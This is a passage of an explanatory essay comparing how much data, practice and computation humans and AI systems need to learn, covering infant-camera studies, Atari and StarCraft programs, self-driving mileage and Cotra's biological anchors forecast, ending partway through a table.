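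A defender of LeCun can answer that a blind child still handles objects, bumps into furniture and learns what happens when a cup tips over. LeCun's claim was always about interaction as well as observation. This answer is a good defence of the idea that intelligence needs contact with a world, but it abandons the argument based on the number of bytes, because nearly all the bytes he counted came through the eyes.

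Blind people learn about the visible world from sighted people's descriptions. This favours Fridman's side of the argument, since it means that language can carry a good deal of what sight would otherwise supply. Some people suggest that humans also generate much of their own material by remembering, imagining and rehearsing, so losing one source affects them less than it would affect a model. Inherited knowledge may fill some of the gap too. A few famous cases are also less clear than they look. Helen Keller, the deafblind author, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, but early experience of sight can't explain how people blind from birth learn.

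The objection shows that general intelligence doesn't require a large volume of visual data. Sighted children may still learn from what they see, since a source can be useful even if another could replace it. But the hundreds of terabytes carried by the optic nerve can't by themselves explain why a child needs so few words.

### Training on a child's own recordings

Researchers can directly test what a machine learns from a child's sights and sounds. SAYCam contains about 400 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* describes how Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University used 61 hours of it in 2024. Those 61 hours all came from one boy, Sam, between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and amount to roughly 1% of his waking time in that period.

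The researchers paired still frames from the video with transcripts of what people were saying. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar when the frame and utterance had occurred together and less similar when they had not, a method called *contrastive learning*. The researchers did not give the model the meaning of any word, and much of the speech was unrelated to what was in view.

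The researchers tested the model by giving it a word such as "ball" and four frames from Sam's recordings, and having it pick the frame that showed a ball. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also recognised many objects in pictures from other sources. It did very well on "sand" and "car", but no better than chance, or worse, on "hand" and "room", a pattern not seen in children. The test covered only nouns for visible things. The result shows that a learner with no built-in rules for language can pick up some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, though Sam may have learned them differently.

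A larger study got much worse results. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) used BabyView, a collection of 863 hours of video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. The researchers trained a contrastive model and a model that learns to write captions, then trained the same designs on similar amounts of other material. Their test covers nouns, adjectives and grammar, and uses words from each model's own training text. Random guessing would score 50%.

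They also measured how well words and pictures matched in each collection. An existing model rated how well each sentence fitted its picture, first in the real pairs and then after shuffling. A score of 0 means the ratings for real and shuffled pairs were indistinguishable, and 1 means the two sets of ratings did not overlap.

| Training material | Match of words and pictures | Contrastive model | Captioning model |
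|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView (infants' cameras) | 0.01 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Ego4D (adults' cameras) | 0.02 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.92 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models trained on infants' video scored close to chance. To check whether poor matching between words and images was the cause, Lin and colleagues assigned wrong captions to the photographs. The contrastive model still scored 65.9% with a quarter of the captions shuffled, 61.2% with three-quarters shuffled, and 48.8% with all of them shuffled. So the method works despite many wrong pairs as long as a fair number of clear ones remain, and an infant's recordings seem to contain few clear pairs.

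The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because they used different data and different tests. Vong's model was trained on recordings from one household, where the same ball and car appear repeatedly, and its main test used frames from those recordings. Lin and colleagues combined recordings from 31 households and tested their models on other pictures, both realistic and cartoon. Some of the earlier model's success probably came from learning what Sam's own things looked like.

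Training on pictures and words together also failed to improve the BabyView models' performance on language tests. The contrastive model's text network scored 72.4% before this training and 71.4% after it. This is evidence against the idea that sight can make up for a shortage of words, at least with present methods.

Infants do learn from this kind of input, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the models lack some of the ways they do it. A child follows a parent's gaze or pointing finger, connects a remark with something that happened a moment ago, and finds out what a word refers to by picking the thing up. A head camera records the results of these actions, but a model trained on the footage never chooses where to look. The researchers hope to show that better methods, not more data, will close the gap, and have opened a competition in which entrants may train only on BabyView. The results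 so far leave both possibilities open, since 863 hours is only about 5% of the time a four-year-old has been awake. Replaying clips improved the Princeton speech models without any new recordings, which gives some support to the researchers' view.

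## Hours of practice in games and driving

Counts of words and bytes cover everything a learner took in. Practice time measures only the hours a learner spends on one skill. It suits games especially well because a person and a program can play the same game and get scores on the same scale.

### Frostbite

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned 49 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, by trial and error from the picture on the screen and the score. On 29 of them it did about as well as a professional games tester, or better. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) examines one of its failures, *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes while avoiding bears and geese, and must get inside before time runs out.

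The tester had practised each game for about two hours. DQN trained on 200 million frames, which at 60 frames a second is about 924 hours, or 38 days of continuous play. It had more than 450 times as much practice as the tester but scored less than a tenth as much. A later version was barely better than random button-pressing after two hours. It reached 19% of the tester's score after 116 hours, 46% after 231 hours, and eventually 83%.

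Two of the researchers, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, then tried the game, each watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube before practising. The tester had averaged 4,335 points over 30 sessions. Ullman scored 3,520 after five minutes and 7,810 after fifteen, while Tenenbaum began with 4,060 and reached 6,710 within twenty minutes. This was an informal trial with two players, and it compares their single games with the tester's average. The video also gave them a good idea of what to aim for. DQN had no such help, and its network started from scratch on every game, so it had to learn to interpret the picture before it could learn to play.

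Lake and colleagues think that people quickly identify a game's objects and goal, then plan how to play. Someone who can play *Frostbite* can also, if asked, collect as many fish as possible, die as quickly as possible, or beat a friend by only a few points. DQN would need retraining for each of these goals.

### AlphaStar's 13,300 years

The largest practice figures come from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar reached the game's highest league and ranked above 99.8% of players.

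AlphaStar learned in two stages. The first was imitation, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. A game lasts about ten minutes:

971,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 9.7 million minutes ≈ 18.5 years.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which versions of the program played one another in a league. Vinyals and colleagues don't give a total in years, but one can work it out from their description. They ran twelve learners for 44 days. Each learner processed about 50,000 steps a second and used every step twice, so it received about 25,000 new ones. A step is one decision by the program and covered 0.369 seconds of game time on average:

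12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 13,300 years.

This is about 1,100 years for each learner. Each had 16,000 matches running at once, which would total about 1,900 years over 44 days at normal speed, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives a much smaller figure of up to 200 years. This is for a single agent rather than the whole league, and for an earlier version that played only one of the game's three races on one map. That version trained for 14 days on 16 of Google's AI chips per agent, while the later one trained for 44 days on 32. Scaling up the 200 years for the extra days and chips gives about 1,260, close to the 1,100 calculated above. The rest of the difference comes from adding up twelve learners.

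The per-agent figure is better for measuring sample efficiency, because a human professional also practises against experienced opponents, and nobody adds their years of practice to the professional's. The league total is more useful for working out what AlphaStar cost, since DeepMind had to pay for all twelve learners.

The required level of skill matters even more. AlphaStar ranked above 84% of players after imitation alone, which used at most 18.5 years of recorded play. Self-play then raised it to the top 0.2%. A person can become competitive with well under a year of total playing time, so people still need less practice, but the difference is much smaller than a factor of 13,300.

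Self-play could not have replaced the human games. In a reduced version of the experiment, agents that made full use of human data reached a rating of 1,540, while those that used none reached 149. A program that starts with random moves is very unlikely to produce an air force and use it well, because that takes thousands of suitable steps before they bring any benefit. Human players also learn from other people's games, but they need far fewer than the nearly one million used to train the program.

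### What people know before they start

A person starting a new game already knows that ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps by making it useless. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and opens a door. They then redrew it in several ways, keeping the layout and rules the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

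| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
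| No helpful visual cues about objects | 20 | 40 |

Without helpful cues, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers had to more than double the pay. The most useful knowledge was very general. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell which things were objects, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key.

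The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning program, using smaller versions of the game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the cues made no significant difference, except that the program needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Its type of network is designed to treat similar patterns alike wherever they appear, so the program also had some built-in knowledge.

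Prior knowledge therefore explains much of how quickly people learn, but these results don't show that it explains all of it. In the simplest game that both played, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million, a ratio of more than 1,300. Redrawing that game doubled the number people needed, which still left a ratio of about 600. In the larger game, hiding every cue about objects slowed people elevenfold. If it had the same effect in the simplest game, the ratio would still be about 120.

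Some of the players' remaining advantage also comes from prior knowledge. They still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that a game has a goal. Dubey and colleagues built another version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely hard themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. They didn't report times for this version, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining advantage comes from prior knowledge and how much from a better way of learning.

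Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the robot had to reach the princess, and moved it straight to her. A program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward because it happened to find prizes hidden in the empty space.

### A program with human assumptions

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave a program called EMPA some of the knowledge that people have. EMPA has built-in assumptions that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that objects of one kind behave alike, that some of them chase or flee, and that things happen when objects touch. It starts without the rules of any particular game. With ten kinds of object, its assumptions still allow more than 10³⁷ different games.

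EMPA first looks for the rules that best explain what it has observed. It then seeks out informative events, mainly contacts between kinds of object it hasn't yet seen touch. Finally, it uses these rules to simulate the results of possible moves and picks a promising plan.

Three hundred people and EMPA played 90 simple games, with 20 people on each game. Every object appeared as a block of plain colour, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. The researchers scored efficiency as

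(levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken).

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human figure on 79 of the 90 games, and it was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of all 90. The researchers also tested DDQN, an improved version of DQN, which was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. DDQN typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while people and EMPA needed only a few contacts.

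This is strong evidence that a machine with suitable assumptions can learn as fast as a person, at least in games like these. But EMPA had two large advantages. It received a list of the objects and their positions, while the people had to look at a screen. The researchers had also written the games in the same description language that EMPA uses for its guesses, so the right answer was always among the guesses it could make. They acknowledge that the approach may work less well where its assumptions fit less closely.

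EMPA's knowledge of objects wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers replaced its purposeful exploration with random exploration, it failed about as many games as DDQN. People may learn quickly because of how they choose what to try next, as well as what they already know.

### Two hours of Atari

Other researchers have built few human assumptions into their programs and looked for better ways to use limited practice. Their standard test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, which gives about 1.9 hours of play per game. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the human player whose scores serve as the baseline had the same practice limit.

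*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that beats the human average under these conditions. As it plays, it learns to predict how each action will change the game and the score. Before moving, it uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions, then adjusts its parameters to favour the choices that came out best. It also revisits earlier play using its latest predictions, so it can keep learning from old experience.

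The benchmark puts all games on one scale:

(program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score).

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human player scores 1, EfficientZero V2 has a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 across 26 games. However, it beat the human player on only 15 of them.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | On the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
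| Breakout | 2 | 31 | 400 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,136 | 0.25 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The first three games account for more than half of the program's total, and the mean of the other 23 is about 1.3. The program does best at fast games that award points often, and badly at games where the player has to explore a maze or carry out a long series of steps before scoring. It never scored in *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. "Superhuman after two hours" is therefore true of the average and of most of the games, but a person is much less likely to fail completely at a game.

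The improvement since DQN is still large. In *Frostbite*, EfficientZero V2 reached about a quarter of the tester's score with two hours of practice, while DQN had less than a tenth after 924 hours. Game-playing programs have clearly become much more sample-efficient in recent years, though Dwarkesh Patel doubts that frontier models have. Game-playing programs have also become somewhat less specialised. Researchers usually train a separate network for each Atari game, but *Mixture-of-World Models* describes a single model for the whole benchmark, with a mean score of 1.10.

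The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) includes a milestone with a stricter time limit. A program must beat human novices on half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge. A novice is easier to beat than a tester with two hours of practice, but the program gets only a sixth of the time.

### Whether imagined practice counts

Such a program's two hours of play include only real play, not the play it imagines or replays. In a set of simulated robot tasks, EfficientZero V2 examines 32 imagined states each time it chooses a movement. At that rate, two hours of play would involve about 64 hours of imagined play, not counting replays of old games. DQN did not examine imagined states, but it replayed each frame about eight more times on average, which raises its total from 924 hours to about 8,300.

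This extra practice takes computing time. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports training times on a single graphics card for two programs that learn from imagined play. DreamerV3 took a little over four hours to learn one game from the usual 100,000 actions, and DIAMOND took about six days. The researchers then trained a new player entirely inside each program's finished simulation of the game, which took another two and a half hours for DreamerV3 and about eleven days for DIAMOND.

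Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objects to leaving such practice out. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, in one case for 40 million games. If someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, Byrnes would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He adds that a person replaying a memory or playing chess in their head isn't paying much attention to anything else. Mental practice therefore takes up time that a person could have spent on new experience.

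He is right if the aim is to compare how well people and machines learn from a given amount of practice. A program shouldn't be credited with learning from two hours of practice if it also practised for many more hours in its own simulation. Someone building a robot, though, has good reason to count only real attempts, because these take time and wear out the machine, while simulated ones need only computing.

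A fair comparison would also have to count a person's mental practice, but nobody knows how much there is. Conscious rehearsal can't add much within two hours of play. Some people suspect that the brain also rehearses unconsciously, perhaps far faster than real time, which would make people and these programs more alike than they seem from elapsed time alone. Byrnes finds this implausible. Until there is evidence either way, it is best to report a program's real and total practice separately.

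### Learning to drive

Patel estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Self-driving car companies have collected far more. Alphabet's Waymo has covered about 200 million miles without a human driver. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles using its Full Self-Driving system, which a person has to supervise. The table converts these miles to hours at an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour. Its last column adds every waking hour of the teenager's first 16 years, about 93,000 hours.

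| Driving | Miles | Hours | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with practice plus 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager's practice | 600 | 20 | 1 | – |
| Waymo, without a driver | 200 million | 6.7 million | 333,000 times | 72 times |
| Tesla, supervised | 10 billion | 333 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Each company's mileage differs from its training data. Finished software drove many of those miles while carrying passengers, so counting them all as training is like counting an experienced driver's whole career as lessons. A company also has to drive many millions of miles to measure how safe its cars are, because serious crashes are rare. However, the table omits the billions of simulated miles on which Waymo trains its software, and each billion would add 33 million hours.

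A common reply is that a 16-year-old has already learned to see, to judge speed and distance, and to guess what a pedestrian will do next. Patel accepts this but says that a teenager has still had 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed. Tesla's mileage fits that range. Waymo's road mileage gives a ratio of only about 70, and raising it above 1,000 takes roughly three billion simulated miles. Counting every waking hour of those 16 years makes the machines look better by comparison, since most of a childhood has little to do with driving. The count also leaves out anything the child inherited, which some people regard as an earlier stage of training.

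Patel makes a similar comparison with robots. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but their robots still can't do complex, open-ended work. The same reply applies, because the operator has been using their hands since infancy.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with Waymo's data, because the teenager also has life experience. But he argues that no known learning algorithm could make use of that experience. Nobody can take a general-purpose algorithm, let it spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, then give it 30 hours in a real car and get a driver as good as a person. If this were possible, he says, somebody would have done it, because it would have been much easier than what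 Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

This is a better argument than the mileage ratio because it gives the machine the same start as the teenager. Its weak point is the inference that nobody can do it because nobody has. A company that wants a robotaxi soon may prefer collecting more driving data to trying expensive general training that might not work. One critic of Byrnes's argument sees about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with a few fairly ordinary additions, could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. If the car drove around the clock, that would be about 17,500 hours, still several hundred times a teenager's practice.

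Developers have begun to make some use of general training. Waymo based its driving simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates many kinds of interactive scenes. The simulator gives the driving software better practice, but the software still needs far more than 30 hours of it.

The same critic thinks that model size is a large part of the explanation, because the software that steers the car has to run on board. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory. At four bits per parameter, that is enough for 32 billion parameters, with no room for the rest of the software. The largest K2 model would fill the memory of 47 such computers. According to scaling laws, a smaller model needs more data to reach the same level of error, so a company that can't enlarge its model has to train it on more miles of driving.

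However, the limit applies to the model in the car, not necessarily to the one that does the learning. A company could train a much larger model in a data centre on fewer miles and then train a small one to imitate it, as some BabyLM teams did with language. The small model might not learn all of the larger one's skill, and nobody has published a test of how many miles this would save. Byrnes doesn't accept model size as an explanation. On present evidence, size probably accounts for some of the mileage but not most of it.

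Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the areas where the cars operate. A teenager with 20 hours of practice may be able to pass a driving test but is not yet as safe as an average driver. The mileage comparison is therefore between different levels of skill, and some of Waymo's extra practice went into reaching the higher one.

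## The brain's computing from birth to adulthood

Counting hours of practice is a way to compare a person and a program on one skill at a time. Forecasters wanted a single figure for everything a person learns, in a unit that also applies to training AI, so they chose computation. Earlier writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had tried to forecast when computers would match the brain's speed. But a computer that fast is useless without the right software, and training that software takes far more computation than running it once. The lifetime anchor therefore multiplies the brain's speed by the time a person takes to grow up.

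The best-known version comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and used her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed.

### How fast the brain computes

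Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do. He wasn't looking for the minimum. He explains that if an old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need fewer.

He consulted more than 30 experts and gives most weight to a method that counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he estimates that each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second:

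10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second.

A simple model of one signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons to determine whether it fires, which gives the same range. He thinks the changes in synapses during learning would probably fit within that range too, though he is unsure. Slower kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, should add little.

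His other methods give a much wider spread.

| Method | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up a simple model of the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scaling up neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scaling up an image-recognition network to match the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Comparing the brain's internal traffic with a supercomputer's | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
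| Physical limit for an ordinary computer running on the brain's 20 watts | 7 × 10²¹ at most |

The retina figures differ because researchers don't know how much of the retina's activity a model has to copy. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith had to guess what share of its capacity goes into recognising images, and he calls some of his inputs "very made-up". Even the physical limit isn't strict, since the brain may not use anything like a computer's arithmetic.

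Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that this takes more than 10²¹. The 10¹⁵ figure that others quote as the brain's speed is the middle of a very uncertain estimate.

### From a second to a lifetime

Cotra supposes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

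10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

The total includes the hours a person spends asleep. Counting only to age 18 would reduce it to about 6 × 10²³, a small change compared with the uncertainty about the brain's speed. Carlsmith's main range alone would put the total between 10²² and 10²⁶.

Cotra wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Even if the lifetime anchor was the best guide, she didn't expect 10²⁴ to be enough, so she took a median about 1,000 times higher, 10²⁷. One reason was that existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets. An inefficient model also has to be larger, so it takes more computation per token and needs more tokens. A brief comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts had found that the inventions typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as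 much energy to make. Finally, babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that a model would have to learn.

She gave this hypothesis a weight of only 5% because, extrapolating from existing neural networks, she expected a model the size of a brain to need many times more training than 10²⁷ FLOP allows. The hypothesis could be right only if a much smaller model were enough, or if researchers quickly found a way for models to learn far more from each example, and she thought both unlikely.

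For economic reasons, Cotra also ruled out totals below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to those up to 10²⁷, which moved the median for the lifetime hypothesis to 10²⁸. The most expensive training run of 2019, AlphaStar's, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Plenty of companies could have paid for a run hundreds of times larger, and would have done so if it had produced something worth trillions of dollars. This is a good argument against the idea that methods known in 2020 needed only a little more computation, but it gives no reason to doubt that an undiscovered method could work with that amount.

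### Evolution and the neural-network anchors

Cotra put most of her weight on three anchors that use the brain's speed but not the length of a childhood. They assume a model that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience and has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 800 times as many as the largest K2 model. They also assume that training data grows with the number of parameters, as it does for existing networks.

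The three anchors differ in what Cotra calls the *effective horizon length*, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, a second or so is enough. For running a company, it might take years. She considered a short, a medium and a long horizon, with medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. With a horizon of one year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, and roughly one example per parameter, the total is

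10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 3 × 10⁷ seconds × 3 × 10¹⁴ examples ≈ 10³⁸ FLOP.

Such a model would need 300 trillion years of experience, while a person needs about thirty. Cotra suspects the difference arises because people inherit their ability to learn quickly. A model without that inheritance might have to acquire the ability by learning new skills over and over, with each attempt lasting months or years.

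Cotra's evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. She assumes the typical animal over that time was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any moment. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. Later summaries give different figures for some of these anchors, but the table uses Cotra's.

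| Anchor | Median FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome (parameters limited to the bytes in human DNA) | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra's weights show that she used the anchors as rough bounds. She was about 80% confident that the long-horizon total would be enough, and about 90% confident that the evolution total would be. AlphaStar's training run took less computation than one second of evolution by her estimate, yet it produced a program far more capable than the first animals with neurons. Evolution also used more computation than necessary, because populations were larger than the search required and survival depended heavily on luck. She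 had only the economic argument for her lower bound, so it was much weaker than her upper bound.

### Actual training runs

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens from a collection of 500 billion. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the lifetime anchor. Most of the table's figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development and estimates the totals for many later models.

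| Year | Model | FLOP | Multiple of the lifetime anchor (10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AlphaStar | 10²³ | 0.1 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
| 2025 | Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| 2026 | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | perhaps 10²⁷ | 1,000 |

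Some of these figures are informed guesses. The most uncertain entries in Epoch AI's database could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, and its figure for Grok 4 relies on vague public statements by xAI. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, speculated about the figure for Mythos Preview based on Anthropic's total supply of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. That much growth from GPT-3 would put the largest training runs of late 2026 at around 3 × 10²⁷.

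Training runs therefore passed the lifetime anchor between 2020 and 2022. If the brain performs only 10¹³ FLOP per second, AlphaStar passed the anchor in 2019. If the brain performs 10¹⁷, Grok-3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Runs are only now reaching the 10²⁷ FLOP that Cotra initially used as the median for her lifetime hypothesis, and at the current rate of growth they should reach 10²⁸ within a year or so.

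Hardware is no longer the obstacle to matching the brain's computation. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that one site could complete more than 20 such runs in a month. Twenty runs take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as 160,000 brains would perform in a month running continuously at Carlsmith's speed. At that rate, the data centre would perform a lifetime's computation in under two hours.

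No human-level AI appeared in 2022. This rules out the idea that any learning method will produce a human-level mind once it has used as much computation as a growing brain. It doesn't count against Cotra's view, because she expected AI to need about 1,000 times more computation than that even if the lifetime anchor was correct. It also doesn't count against the view that the brain has a better algorithm.

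Capability didn't jump at any particular amount of computation either. The largest K2 model, from 2026, used slightly less computation than PaLM, yet it can carry out long searches and work with tools, which PaLM couldn't. It also used twice a lifetime's computation to process some 150,000 times as many words as a child hears, which is far less computation per word than a brain uses. At the other end of the table, Grok 4's developers pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Today's best models often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. They reached that point gradually, through better methods as well as larger training runs.

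### Whether biology says anything about AI's needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the amount of computation used by the brain or by evolution is specific to that process and does not constrain how much a different algorithm would need.

Ordinary software shows how large such a difference can be. A simple way to sort a million names is to compare every name with every other, which takes about a trillion comparisons. A good sorting program needs only about 20 million. Someone who knew only the slow method would overestimate the work required by a factor of 50,000, even if they counted its comparisons correctly.

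Yudkowsky is right that a biological figure can't be a minimum, and Carlsmith makes the same point with his bridge comparison. The figure is a maximum only if engineers can find a method at least as good as nature's. That is a much safer assumption about evolution than about childhood, because a large enough computer could imitate evolution's blind search, but nobody knows how to copy the way a child learns. Yudkowsky's criticism is therefore weaker against the evolution anchor, but at 10⁴¹ FLOP that anchor is too high to be of much practical use.

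In a 2022 guide to Cotra's report, Epoch AI suggested treating her forecast as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. Training one enormous model with known methods is a brute-force approach, and any cleverer approach would get there sooner. Yudkowsky's objection is then a reason to expect earlier dates, as he concluded himself. He thought researchers would probably find a new method before the 2050s if existing ones were going to take that long.

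Byrnes thinks that Cotra dismissed the lifetime anchor too quickly. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he assumes that human intelligence depends mainly on a learning algorithm, that this algorithm is fundamentally different from today's neural networks, and that researchers will eventually discover and understand it. He doesn't fully accept these assumptions himself, but if they hold, most of Cotra's objections are no longer persuasive. The data requirements of existing networks don't show how much data a different algorithm would need, and companies couldn't have used a method that nobody had discovered.

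He also accuses her of counting the same inefficiency twice by adding a penalty for human inventions usually being less efficient than natural ones. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer arithmetic, so his 10¹⁵ FLOP per second includes the inefficiency of using a computer to do a brain's work.

Byrnes expects the true figure to be well below 10²⁴ once engineers have had a few years to improve the software. Carlsmith's estimate is for imitating neurons, and a programmer who understands what the neurons do can usually take a shortcut. For example, an animal may use a ring of 30 neurons to produce a regular rhythm. Simulating all 30 and their connections takes a lot of arithmetic, but one line of code that calculates a sine wave can produce the same rhythm. Byrnes thinks there is a more than 25% chance that, within ten years of someone discovering the algorithm,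 companies could be training transformative models for less than $10 million each.

His point about double counting is valid against the comparison with other inventions. It doesn't resolve Cotra's worry about innate knowledge, because a newborn brain may already contain things that the learning algorithm would have to be given or find out. The rest of his case follows from his assumptions. Training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP can't refute it, since none of them used the algorithm he has in mind. The lifetime anchor also can't be used to predict when AI of this kind will arrive, because that algorithm still has to be discovered.

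### Why the forecast came out too late

Cotra's report gave a median date of around 2050, and two years later she moved it up to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander examines why even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. He relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared an updated version of Cotra's model with Epoch AI's data.

The model tracks *effective computing*, the computation in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. The first forecast figure in the table is the forecast total divided by the forecast for algorithms.

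| Growth per year | Forecast | Crox's figures from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
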